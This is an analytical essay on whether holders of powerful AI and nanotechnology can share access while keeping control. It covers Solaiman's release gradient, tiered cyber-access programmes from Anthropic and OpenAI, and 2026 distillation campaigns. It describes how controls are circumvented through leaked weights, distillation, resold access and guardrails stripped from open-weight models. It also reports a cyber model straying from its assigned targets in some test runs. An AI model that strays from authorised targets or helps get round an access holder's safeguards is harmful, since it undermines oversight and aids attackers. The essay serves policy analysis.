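# Sharing access while keeping control: can the holder of a decisive technology keep its lead, and does controlled release concentrate power?

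## What it means to share a technology and keep control of it

Controlled release means that the holder of a technology, which may be a company or a state, keeps possession of it and lets others use it on the holder's terms. Advanced artificial intelligence is the main current example, because most of the strongest AI models run on computers that their developers own or rent, and customers reach them over the internet. People who study the practice disagree about where it leads. It may spread the benefits of a dangerous technology without spreading the danger, but it may also leave a few organisations with power that nobody can later take from them.

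A hypothetical company runs three versions of one AI model. The public version answers questions and writes programs, but filters block any request to find a way into someone else's computer. Vetted customers, such as the security teams of banks and hospitals, get a version without that filter so they can find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The company's staff use a stronger version with no filters, partly to build the next model. Outsiders may not know that the staff version exists.

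Everyone in this story has the *use* of the technology, but only the company has *possession* of it. The company holds the model weights, the numbers that a computer uses to turn a question into an answer. A large model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Customers never receive a copy. They send their questions to the company's machines, which run the model and send back only the answers. *Control* is the power to decide who gets which version, and to change that decision later.

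Control usually rests on possession, but someone can have one without the other. A thief with a copy of the model's weights possesses them without permission. A government that can order the company to cut off its foreign customers has some control without possessing the weights. An engineer at the company who can log in to the staff version may have no say over who else gets access.

*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, by Toby Shevlane, describes how OpenAI controlled access to its language model GPT-3. Researchers could study copies that stayed with OpenAI, companies needed OpenAI's approval before they built the model into a product, and OpenAI banned some uses, such as targeted political advertising. OpenAI could watch for violations and cut off the violator. Shevlane calls this structured access, and the access programmes of 2026 are later forms of it. He favours it mainly because a developer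 that still has the only copy of a technology can withdraw it. With new technologies, it is often too late to reverse the effects by the time they are clear, a problem theorists call the Collingridge dilemma.

The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, no longer has that option. It can publish a better model or a warning, but the copies already downloaded will keep working. A withheld model, such as the invented company's staff version, is at the opposite extreme. The holder uses it but offers it to no one outside, or only to a few. Giving different users different versions or permissions, as the company does, is called tiered access.

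Control of a technology becomes worrying when it gives the holder a lead large enough to prevail against everyone else combined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. He distinguished it from a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which the holder might then set up. A singleton could be a tyranny or a democratic world government, so it is not bad by definition.

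Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what everybody else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be today. Similarly, the staff version might be overwhelming if nobody else has anything like it, but merely useful if millions of people already defend themselves with the public version. The important gap is therefore between what the holder keeps and what others can use, and the holder sets that gap until a rival catches up.

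### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six options for releasing an AI system, though debates often sound as if there were only two, open and closed. It draws on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The examples are dated, but the distinctions still apply. The last column of the table follows from who ends up holding the weights.

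| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with hand-picked samples | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher | There is nothing to take back |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at intervals | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months | Only the parts still to come |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT | Yes |
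| Cloud or API (application programming interface) | A connection through which their own software can query the model | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything that went into making them | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM | No |

The developer gives up most of its control at the step from API access to download, because users then hold the weights. On a hosted or API service, the developer can log what users do, cap the number of requests and revoke an account. Once people have the download, as Solaiman points out, they can weaken or switch off the safety controls, and the developer can hardly track what they do next. Restricting the download to approved people helps only somewhat, because researchers share files with each other. Staged release is more of a timetable than a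 level of access, and the developer may not be able to keep to it. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after twelve days.

Solaiman's six levels are an attempt to manage the tension between sharing power and limiting harm. Only a handful of organisations have the data, computing power and commercial reach to build powerful systems. Keeping those systems closed gives the same organisations a say over how the systems behave and where the whole field goes, while the people most affected by the systems rarely work there. But openness carries risks, because a model that writes fluent text can also write fluent disinformation, and the range of possible harms grows with the range of things a model can do. Solaiman does not say which aim should take priority. Selective access may keep out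 people with bad intentions, but it does not resolve the tension, because the developer still decides who gets access, and Solaiman counts that decision as itself a contribution to concentrated power.

Developers' choices in those years fit the tension fairly well. After OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, closing or limiting access to language models became more common. Models with fewer than six billion parameters (roughly, weights) were mostly released more openly, while more powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. Caution and commercial self-interest would each produce this pattern, so we can't infer the motive from the pattern alone.

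However, the gradient measures only what outsiders get, not what insiders do in the meantime. An abandoned experiment on a forgotten disk and the invented company's staff version would both count as fully closed, but only the staff version gives anybody power. Solaiman is also concerned with influence over a research field and with the cultural values of Western companies in systems that people use worldwide. That is much less power than the world domination Bostrom considers, even if both begin with somebody deciding who gets access.

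### The same problem in nanotechnology

People worried about this combination of dangers twenty years before anyone worried about access to chatbots. The technology was molecular manufacturing, which means building products by joining atoms and molecules under computer control. The engineer Eric Drexler had made the idea famous in the 1980s. Nobody has built a molecular factory, but on Drexler's figures a self-contained tabletop model could copy itself in an hour. If every copy did the same, one factory would become more than sixteen million in a day, given enough raw material. These factories could make weapons as easily as water filters.

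Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small non-profit think tank that Treder had co-founded in 2002 to prepare policy for this. Treder (2006), in *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, set out what CRN meant by "responsible". The world should forestall a new arms race. It should prevent a monopoly by any one nation, bloc of nations or multinational corporation. And it should share the benefits as widely as possible. (He added environmental rules and precautions against economic collapse.)

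Each of these aims is reasonable, but they conflict. The easiest way to stop an arms race is to limit the technology to one holder, which creates a monopoly. Letting many parties build it is the easiest way to break that monopoly, but it invites an arms race. In a 2006 article for *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, Treder explained why he feared both. Countries that could design and build a new weapon within days might never reach the standoff that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, because their arsenals could grow too fast. But a nation, company or individual that alone had the technology could "literally rule the world" before long.

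CRN's earlier answer to the puzzle closely resembles today's AI services. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed regulating nanofactories separately from their products. A car built by a nanofactory cannot build anything itself, so an authority can judge it like any other car. The factory is the dangerous part, so they argued for giving people factories that make only approved products.

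Their "personal nanofactory" would be about the size of a microwave oven. It would need permission from a central controller each time its owner requested a product, and it would build only approved designs that carried a cryptographic signature. A medical tool could be restricted to a doctor's request, a commercial product to buyers who had paid, and an unfinished invention to its inventor. The factory would report attempts at tampering as they happened. The controller could remotely disable a whole model line if a security flaw turned up, and a machine that lost its connection could permanently disable itself.

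Inventors could still design almost any product using prefabricated blocks a thousand atoms on a side. Each block would contain a billion atoms and be several times smaller than a bacterium, but blocks of this size would be too coarse to assemble the machinery of another nanofactory.

Phoenix and Treder wanted these machines in ordinary homes, partly out of generosity and partly because they thought withholding the technology would create pent-up demand and an uncontrollable black market. A second, independent project would be easier and more dangerous than the original, and wide use under restrictions was meant to remove the motive for starting one.

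Personal nanofactories would be much harder to control than AI, because their owners would have the machines at home. A customer of the invented company uses its technology without possessing it, whereas the controller of a nanofactory would have to rely on locks, signatures and a network connection. Phoenix and Treder thought the control structure could be made "virtually unbreakable", but they conceded that anyone who got a machine to build unapproved products could make an unrestricted factory and hand out copies. A single success anywhere would therefore be enough to defeat the controls. By 2006 Treder sounded less sure. He imagined a traveller smuggling in a nanofactory the size of a penny and using it to build larger ones, and he allowed that it might be impossible to control where the machines were. Stolen model weights pose much the same problem, which is a good reason for AI companies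 to keep the weights on servers they control.

Even perfect locks would leave open who runs the controller. An office that can permit or forbid every product and switch off every factory has the monopoly that CRN set out to prevent, held through permissions instead of machines. CRN saw at least part of this problem. In its 2003 press release, *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology*, it argued that no existing body could do the job and that a collaborative international one might take twenty years to create, longer than the technology itself. Treder later judged a single international development programme the safest course, "in an ideal world". But in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix also listed "worldwide oppressive governance" among the dangers, alongside a fast-moving arms race. They had a detailed design for the locks but no comparable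 plan for ensuring that whoever controlled them could be trusted.

### Lasting leads and lasting power

*Corporate Cornucopia* (Michael Vassar, 2006) considers the case where the controller is a company, assuming a rational, profit-seeking developer with rivals a few years behind. The company would sell restricted products and keep the manufacturing technique to itself or share it with a few trusted partners. Some products would contain locators that stopped them from working outside the buyer's licensed region. The company would sell computers good enough to dominate the market but far below the best it could make, partly because Vassar feared what others might do with cheap computing power, above all build AI. In today's terms, the company would withhold its best model and release a weaker one that still beat the competition.

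He also expected early sales to bring in enough money to buy public opinion and political influence, as far as these can be bought quickly. If the public turned hostile, the company might slow the government down by raising its borrowing costs gradually, so that nobody took it for an attack. This is one writer's speculation about a technology that does not exist, and it shouldn't count as evidence of how companies behave. Still, the company he describes guards a trade secret, sells things people want, and ends up working to weaken the state that might regulate it, without conquering anyone.

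Whether a holder can keep its lead while many other people use the technology is a separate question from how that lead would affect the distribution of power. A lead is a relation between the holder and its rivals. The holder's power over everyone else also depends on whether courts and legislatures can still overrule it, whether users can switch to another supplier, how much more capable the withheld version is than the public one, and who inside the organisation decides. Imagine two companies, each five years ahead of its nearest competitor. At one, outside inspectors examine everything the staff do with its best model, and the law requires the company to serve all customers on equal terms. At the other, one executive decides who gets access and nobody outside can check. The second company poses a greater political danger, even though its technical lead is the same.

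Even a short lead could be dangerous, because a few months might be enough for entrenchment. Entrenched power is power that its holder can keep because nobody else can remove it any longer, and the starkest example is a coup carried out with the help of AI. By contrast, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and it did not become entrenched. A few early bombs may not have given it a decisive strategic advantage, since the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army. But the American government did not test whether they had, and its monopoly ended without a singleton.

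## How access is granted without handing over the technology

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb involved no customers, but a company with a powerful AI model usually wants many. It therefore has to let strangers use the model without letting them obtain a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) divides the controls this requires into two kinds. *Use controls* determine who may use the system, for what purpose, and how much. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting round the use controls by altering the system or building another like it.

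A developer that doesn't want its language model to give medical diagnoses could leave medical text out of the training data, or refuse access to anyone who wants to use the model for diagnosis. Neither measure works if users can download the model, because they can retrain it on the missing texts or pass it to people the developer refused. The developer therefore also has to prevent users from modifying or sharing the model.

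Some developers have tried to keep control of a system by publishing only part of the information needed to run it. Shevlane thought this couldn't work, because users either know too little to run the system at all or know enough to do anything with it. For example, researchers at Microsoft worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't get replies from it unless they found a substitute for that code online, and those who did had the complete chatbot, which could still give offensive replies.

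A company can avoid this dilemma by letting people use its model without giving them a copy. If it offers the model through a cloud service, it can check every query, and users have no model file to retrain.

Developers can attempt the same thing on a user's own computer. They can encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, or add extra weights that ruin its performance if anyone tampers with the model. Shevlane considered this difficult, and it has the same weakness as the nanofactory's locks. Some developers will have to try anyway, because products such as self-driving cars can't rely on an internet connection.

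Customers of a cloud service can still adapt the model or study it. The company can let them fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) on its servers, after vetting the changes. Outside researchers can send in a program that examines the model's inner workings, and the company can run the program and return the results. However, customers always receive the model's answers and can train a new model on them (distillation). Query limits slow this.

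Shevlane also replied to the objection that structured access centralises power in the hands of developers. He argued that people who download a model can use it as they like but gain no say over how anyone else uses it. Giving people that say would require a government or an independent body to set rules for the developer. This is a fair point against the idea that downloads are democratic, but developers keep their power until someone sets such rules, and in the programmes of 2026 the companies mostly wrote their own.

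### One request, step by step

Suppose a bank employs a "red team" to attack its own systems and find holes before criminals do. A team member wants an AI model to write a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for the software behind the bank's website. Anthropic's public models may well block this, so the bank applies for Red Team Access, the middle of the three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

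The identity check comes first. The bank gives its legal name, address and registration number, and proves that it has a security programme, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It names the testing team and its leader, and shows that the team is competent through professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. It attests that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. This step gives the holder *exclusion*, the ability to keep people out.

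Next, the bank accepts the terms. They forbid extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and they allow work only on the bank's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for its clients needs separate approval for each service it sells. In a "managed service", the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only a finished report. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves. The terms can't block a forbidden request, but they give Anthropic grounds for removing whoever made it. They also exclude people who have never dealt with Anthropic.

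The bank's administrator then adds up to 75 members of the named team to a separate workspace. These members can't sign in with API keys, the long passwords that programs use, because a thief with a stolen key could pose as the bank. If the bank exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra people.

When the tester sends the request, a service of this kind can screen it with a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. The classifier can check the question before the model sees it and the answer before the user does. The model may also refuse because of its training. Anthropic adjusts the cyber safeguards to the bank's tier, so a request for an exploit should go through, though the company warns that some legitimate work will still be blocked. It leaves the safeguards against biological misuse unchanged. The filters thus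 block some requests even from people who have passed the identity check.

Logging lets the holder *observe* how the technology is used. Anthropic requires members of the programme to let it retain their data, and by default people review the requests that its automated systems flag. In this case the log would describe an unrepaired hole in a bank's website, which is sensitive information to leave with a supplier. Some organisations are exempt from retention, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control. The company is willing to lose business to keep the reviews. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support them, so for now only exempt organisations can use the programme there.

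The holder also earns *income* from access. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of a word. TecAdmin (2026), a technology site that compiled prices from the companies' pages, lists Claude Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the tester submits 200,000 tokens of the website's code and gets 20,000 tokens back, the bank pays $2.40. The holder can change the price, too. Google set the introductory prices of two of its Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December 2026.

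Finally, Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can cut off the bank without recovering anything, because the bank's next request will fail. This *power to withdraw* covers only future use, so the bank keeps every exploit it has already received. Customers who break no rules can also lose access. OpenAI scheduled several older models, including GPT-5, for shutdown on 11 December 2026, and in June a US government directive suspended Anthropic's two newest models for everyone.

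The holder keeps changing the terms of access. The programme had a single level of access until 6 October 2026. From 15 December, even its lowest tier, Defense Access, requires phishing-resistant sign-in and no longer accepts long-lived API keys, so customers who want to stay have to change their own security to meet the holder's requirements.

### The programmes of 2026

These arrangements grew out of a much simpler one. Anthropic had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Instead of making the model generally available, the company announced a programme for defenders on 7 April 2026.

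Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which recipients could spend only on its model, and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The bank's request would have cost $7.50 at that price.

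On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme's roughly 200 participants were at most about a thousandth of that number. They were well placed to fix software that everyone else uses, but most defenders had to wait for others to patch it.

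A week later Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general customers and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing participants. According to ForkLog (2026), both had the same foundation, and Mythos 5 ran without some of the standard restrictions. Anthropic kept this split in later versions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are one underlying model with two levels of cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

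Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same, so customers qualify for Mythos by passing verification, not by paying more. Anthropic's rules let verified individuals use Mythos models under Defense Access, although TecAdmin describes Mythos 5.2 as available only to organisations. The arrangement is convenient for Anthropic because much of the gap between what the public and vetted users get lies in the safeguards, which it can change without giving anyone a different model. It changed them in November, and by its own count Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did.

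OpenAI varies access between users partly by training different models for them. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 10 August 2026) announced two tiers in the company's programme for cyber defenders. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

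OpenAI tested these offers on an internal set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the outer filters made almost no difference on the hardest requests, because the model's training still led it to refuse. OpenAI had to train another version before its vetted users could do this kind of work. (That version was not better at everything. It scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding flaws and reporting them, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.)

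On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its flagship GPT-6 Astra. It is the company's first specialised cyber model rated "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting a specified flaw in a remote target, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor.

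GPT-6 Cyber also stayed within its assigned targets more reliably. Without special safety instructions, it strayed in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. These are OpenAI's own results and have had little independent checking so far, though Mozilla has confirmed the flaws found in Firefox and released fixes for many of them. At first, only selected Daybreak Red customers could use the model, and by default their software had to connect from approved networks. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks.

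Google restricted access to two of its models for only about two weeks each, whereas Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Business Today reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, and TecAdmin dates the release to 13 October. Google's most capable reasoning model, Gemini 4 Carbon, went to cyber defenders as a preview in late October and became generally available on 10 November.

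By late November the main offers from Anthropic and OpenAI looked like this:

| Offer | What it permits | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General use with full safeguards | Customers generally |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | Verified individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Verified organisations, up to 75 users |
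| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Defensive work with general models, without the system-level filters | Approved individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research with specially trained models | Approved individuals and organisations; GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers first |

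### Hand-picked partners or published criteria

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself. It said that a successful attack on the software of any organisation in the June group could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among the newcomers. Other organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

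At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a few trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI wrote that this sort of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad who need them. Daybreak reflects that view, since anyone who does authorised security work can apply. OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations to screen applicants.

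Anthropic never presented its list of partners as permanent. It chose only a few because general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and it knew of no developer that had them. It also expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without any protection against misuse. With so little time, it made sense to start with the software that the most people depend on. That is a good argument for the order of priority but a weaker defence of how Anthropic chose its partners, since it could have published its criteria in April and still dealt with the most important applicants first.

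The two companies' methods have since become more similar. Anthropic now publishes detailed requirements for its tiers, and it moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access. OpenAI chose the first users of GPT-6 Cyber from customers it had already approved. Written criteria help applicants, who can see what they lack and reapply to Anthropic after seven days. But Anthropic warns that meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

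Criteria also favour applicants with paperwork. A small testing firm without the industry's usual credentials can still apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. Such a firm would not qualify in its first year, however skilled its founders were. Anthropic could include the founders on a hand-picked list, but only if someone there had heard of them.

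### The complaint from defenders

People who defend computer systems have complained about these limits throughout. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates across the leading models, as the companies tried to help defenders without helping criminals. After OpenAI set up its tiers, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

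OpenAI's own figures partly support the complaint. A 2.0% completion rate is little use to someone who has to show that a flaw is dangerous before a colleague will fix it. Another test required models to build working exploits for known flaws in programs such as GitLab. The newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refused every task under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them, according to kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, it acknowledged that their tighter safeguards restrict some legitimate security research.

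The companies reply that they are widening access as fast as they safely can. In a cybersecurity plan from April, OpenAI argued for equipping trusted defenders "faster than adversaries can adapt", and by November it said thousands of security professionals were in Daybreak. Those who need exploits can apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others that run essential services. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that Anthropic set up a smaller fund of $35 million in usage credits, partly for open-source developers.

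Subsidies solve only part of this problem. They help a town's water utility that couldn't afford the service, but not an independent researcher whose requests the model refuses. OpenAI will consider individuals for Daybreak Red, whereas Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Although that is quick for a review, it is slow for someone whose network is already under attack, and an attacker using a downloaded model needs no approval.

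The companies require all these forms because a request to break into a bank's website can be worded identically whether it comes from the bank's tester or a thief, and no filter can distinguish the two from the words alone. Relaxing the filter for everybody would help both, so the holder has to check who is asking if it wants to help the tester and refuse the thief. These checks also make honest people wait and turn some of them away.

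Whether the checks are worth the inconvenience to defenders depends on how much an attacker can do with an unrestricted open-weight model. OpenAI's completion rates don't show this, because they compare only OpenAI's own models. If open-weight models are far behind the withheld ones, the checks deny criminals something valuable and are probably worth it. The closer open-weight models come to the withheld ones, the less the checks protect anyone, and the more justified the researchers' complaint is.

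## How the technology escapes through shared access

Open-weight models may be getting closer to withheld models because their developers copy the withheld ones, or because those developers would have made the same progress anyway. A company that shares its model with nobody can still lose its lead if someone steals the weights, an engineer takes what she knows to a competitor, or researchers elsewhere publish the same idea or discover it independently.

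Sharing access gives the technology more ways to escape. Customers can train their own models on the answers they receive (distillation) or resell their access to people the holder has refused. Rivals can see that a product works and set out to build one like it. Only losses through these routes result from sharing. If a rival would need twelve months to catch up without access to the holder's model and eight months with it, sharing shortens the holder's lead by four months.

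The holder of a model would have to guard its weights against theft even if only its own staff used them, so weight theft is mostly a separate problem from shared access. Sharing does add some risk, because serving millions of customers means keeping copies on many servers, some of them in partners' data centres, which gives a thief more places to try. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* lists encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and tighter access controls among OpenAI's precautions. In the copying campaigns that AI companies disclosed in 2026, the copiers did not need to steal weights, because they could ask the models questions and keep the answers.

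### What a copier collects

In distillation, the copier starts with its own model, the *student*, which has already learned the basics from a large body of text. To improve the student's programming, for example, the copier sends tens of thousands of programming tasks to a stronger model, the *teacher*, and stores each task with the teacher's answer. It then adjusts the student's weights, a little at a time, to make the student more likely to give the stored answers. The student begins to behave like the teacher on similar tasks, even though it never receives the teacher's weights.

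Besides collecting answers, copiers had Anthropic's Claude models write out the reasoning behind an answer or grade other answers against a list of criteria, according to the company's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The grades can serve as rewards in *reinforcement learning*, in which the student attempts tasks itself and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The teacher can also supply the tasks. Developers routinely do all this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors doing it with Claude in violation of its terms of service.

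OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, and it tested how much the hidden part would help someone copy a model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how the company trained two copies of one student model on a teacher model's work on programming and defensive security tasks. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw what a user normally sees. After the first round of training, the copy with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After a further round of reinforcement learning, it did better only with the most computing power tested, and at lower levels the other copy did better, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. The hidden reasoning seems to be useful to a copier but not essential.

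Abilities should transfer best when the teacher answers freely and the copier can collect many examples. Programming, software tool use and long autonomous tasks meet both conditions, and they are the abilities Anthropic said its competitors were after. An ability that the teacher refuses to show should transfer badly.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seems to fit this expectation. It did well on general tests, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, found it much weaker at attacking software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in the institutes' tests on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their outer filters off. The American models gained full control of the target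 on 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, and that Anthropic's filters kept the most dangerous answers out of the training data. That would explain the pattern, but other explanations are possible. Chinese models have trailed American ones on cyber tasks since at least early 2025, and Moonshot may have spent less effort on attack skills. Filtering also did not make Kimi K3 harmless, since the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

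OpenAI also warns that ordinary answers about programming and defence may teach a student model skills that it can use for attack. If so, filtering out dangerous answers would slow the transfer of dangerous abilities but not stop it.

### The disclosures of 2026

In February, Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each new release gives copiers a better model to learn from. When Anthropic released one during the campaign it attributed to MiniMax, the copier moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

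Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September. It named seven firms, and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) gave the number of exchanges for five of them. The table compares these figures with those from February.

| Accused firm | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
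| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total, though Anthropic may also have become better at detecting them. The number of accounts is a poor guide to the size of a campaign. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* put the number of accounts in Alibaba's campaign at just over 3,500, which works out at about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with an average of under 700 in February.

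Some of these cases combined copying with resale. Anthropic says Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the replies as Kimi's, and then trained on them. The customers didn't know, and some of their secrets ended up with Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* described one request, probably from someone in the Chinese military, about a person tracked by hundreds of street cameras in Chengdu.

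Anthropic also accused MiniMax of selling access to American models through a shell company, and SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Someone who only buys resold access can use a model without possessing it, and loses that use when the holder closes the account. Buyers of transcripts can keep them indefinitely, and the person who sells them may once have been an honest customer.

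OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a smaller campaign aimed at the hidden reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July and later found related activity across more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether a single actor was behind the whole campaign. It published no success rate, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* noted. By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

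The US government went further than either company in a joint advisory issued in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It named five of the seven firms Anthropic had named, plus StepFun, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

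### Replies and missing proof

Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reported that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the American accusation against the company "entirely unfounded". After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called its claims groundless and told the United States to stop smearing Chinese firms.

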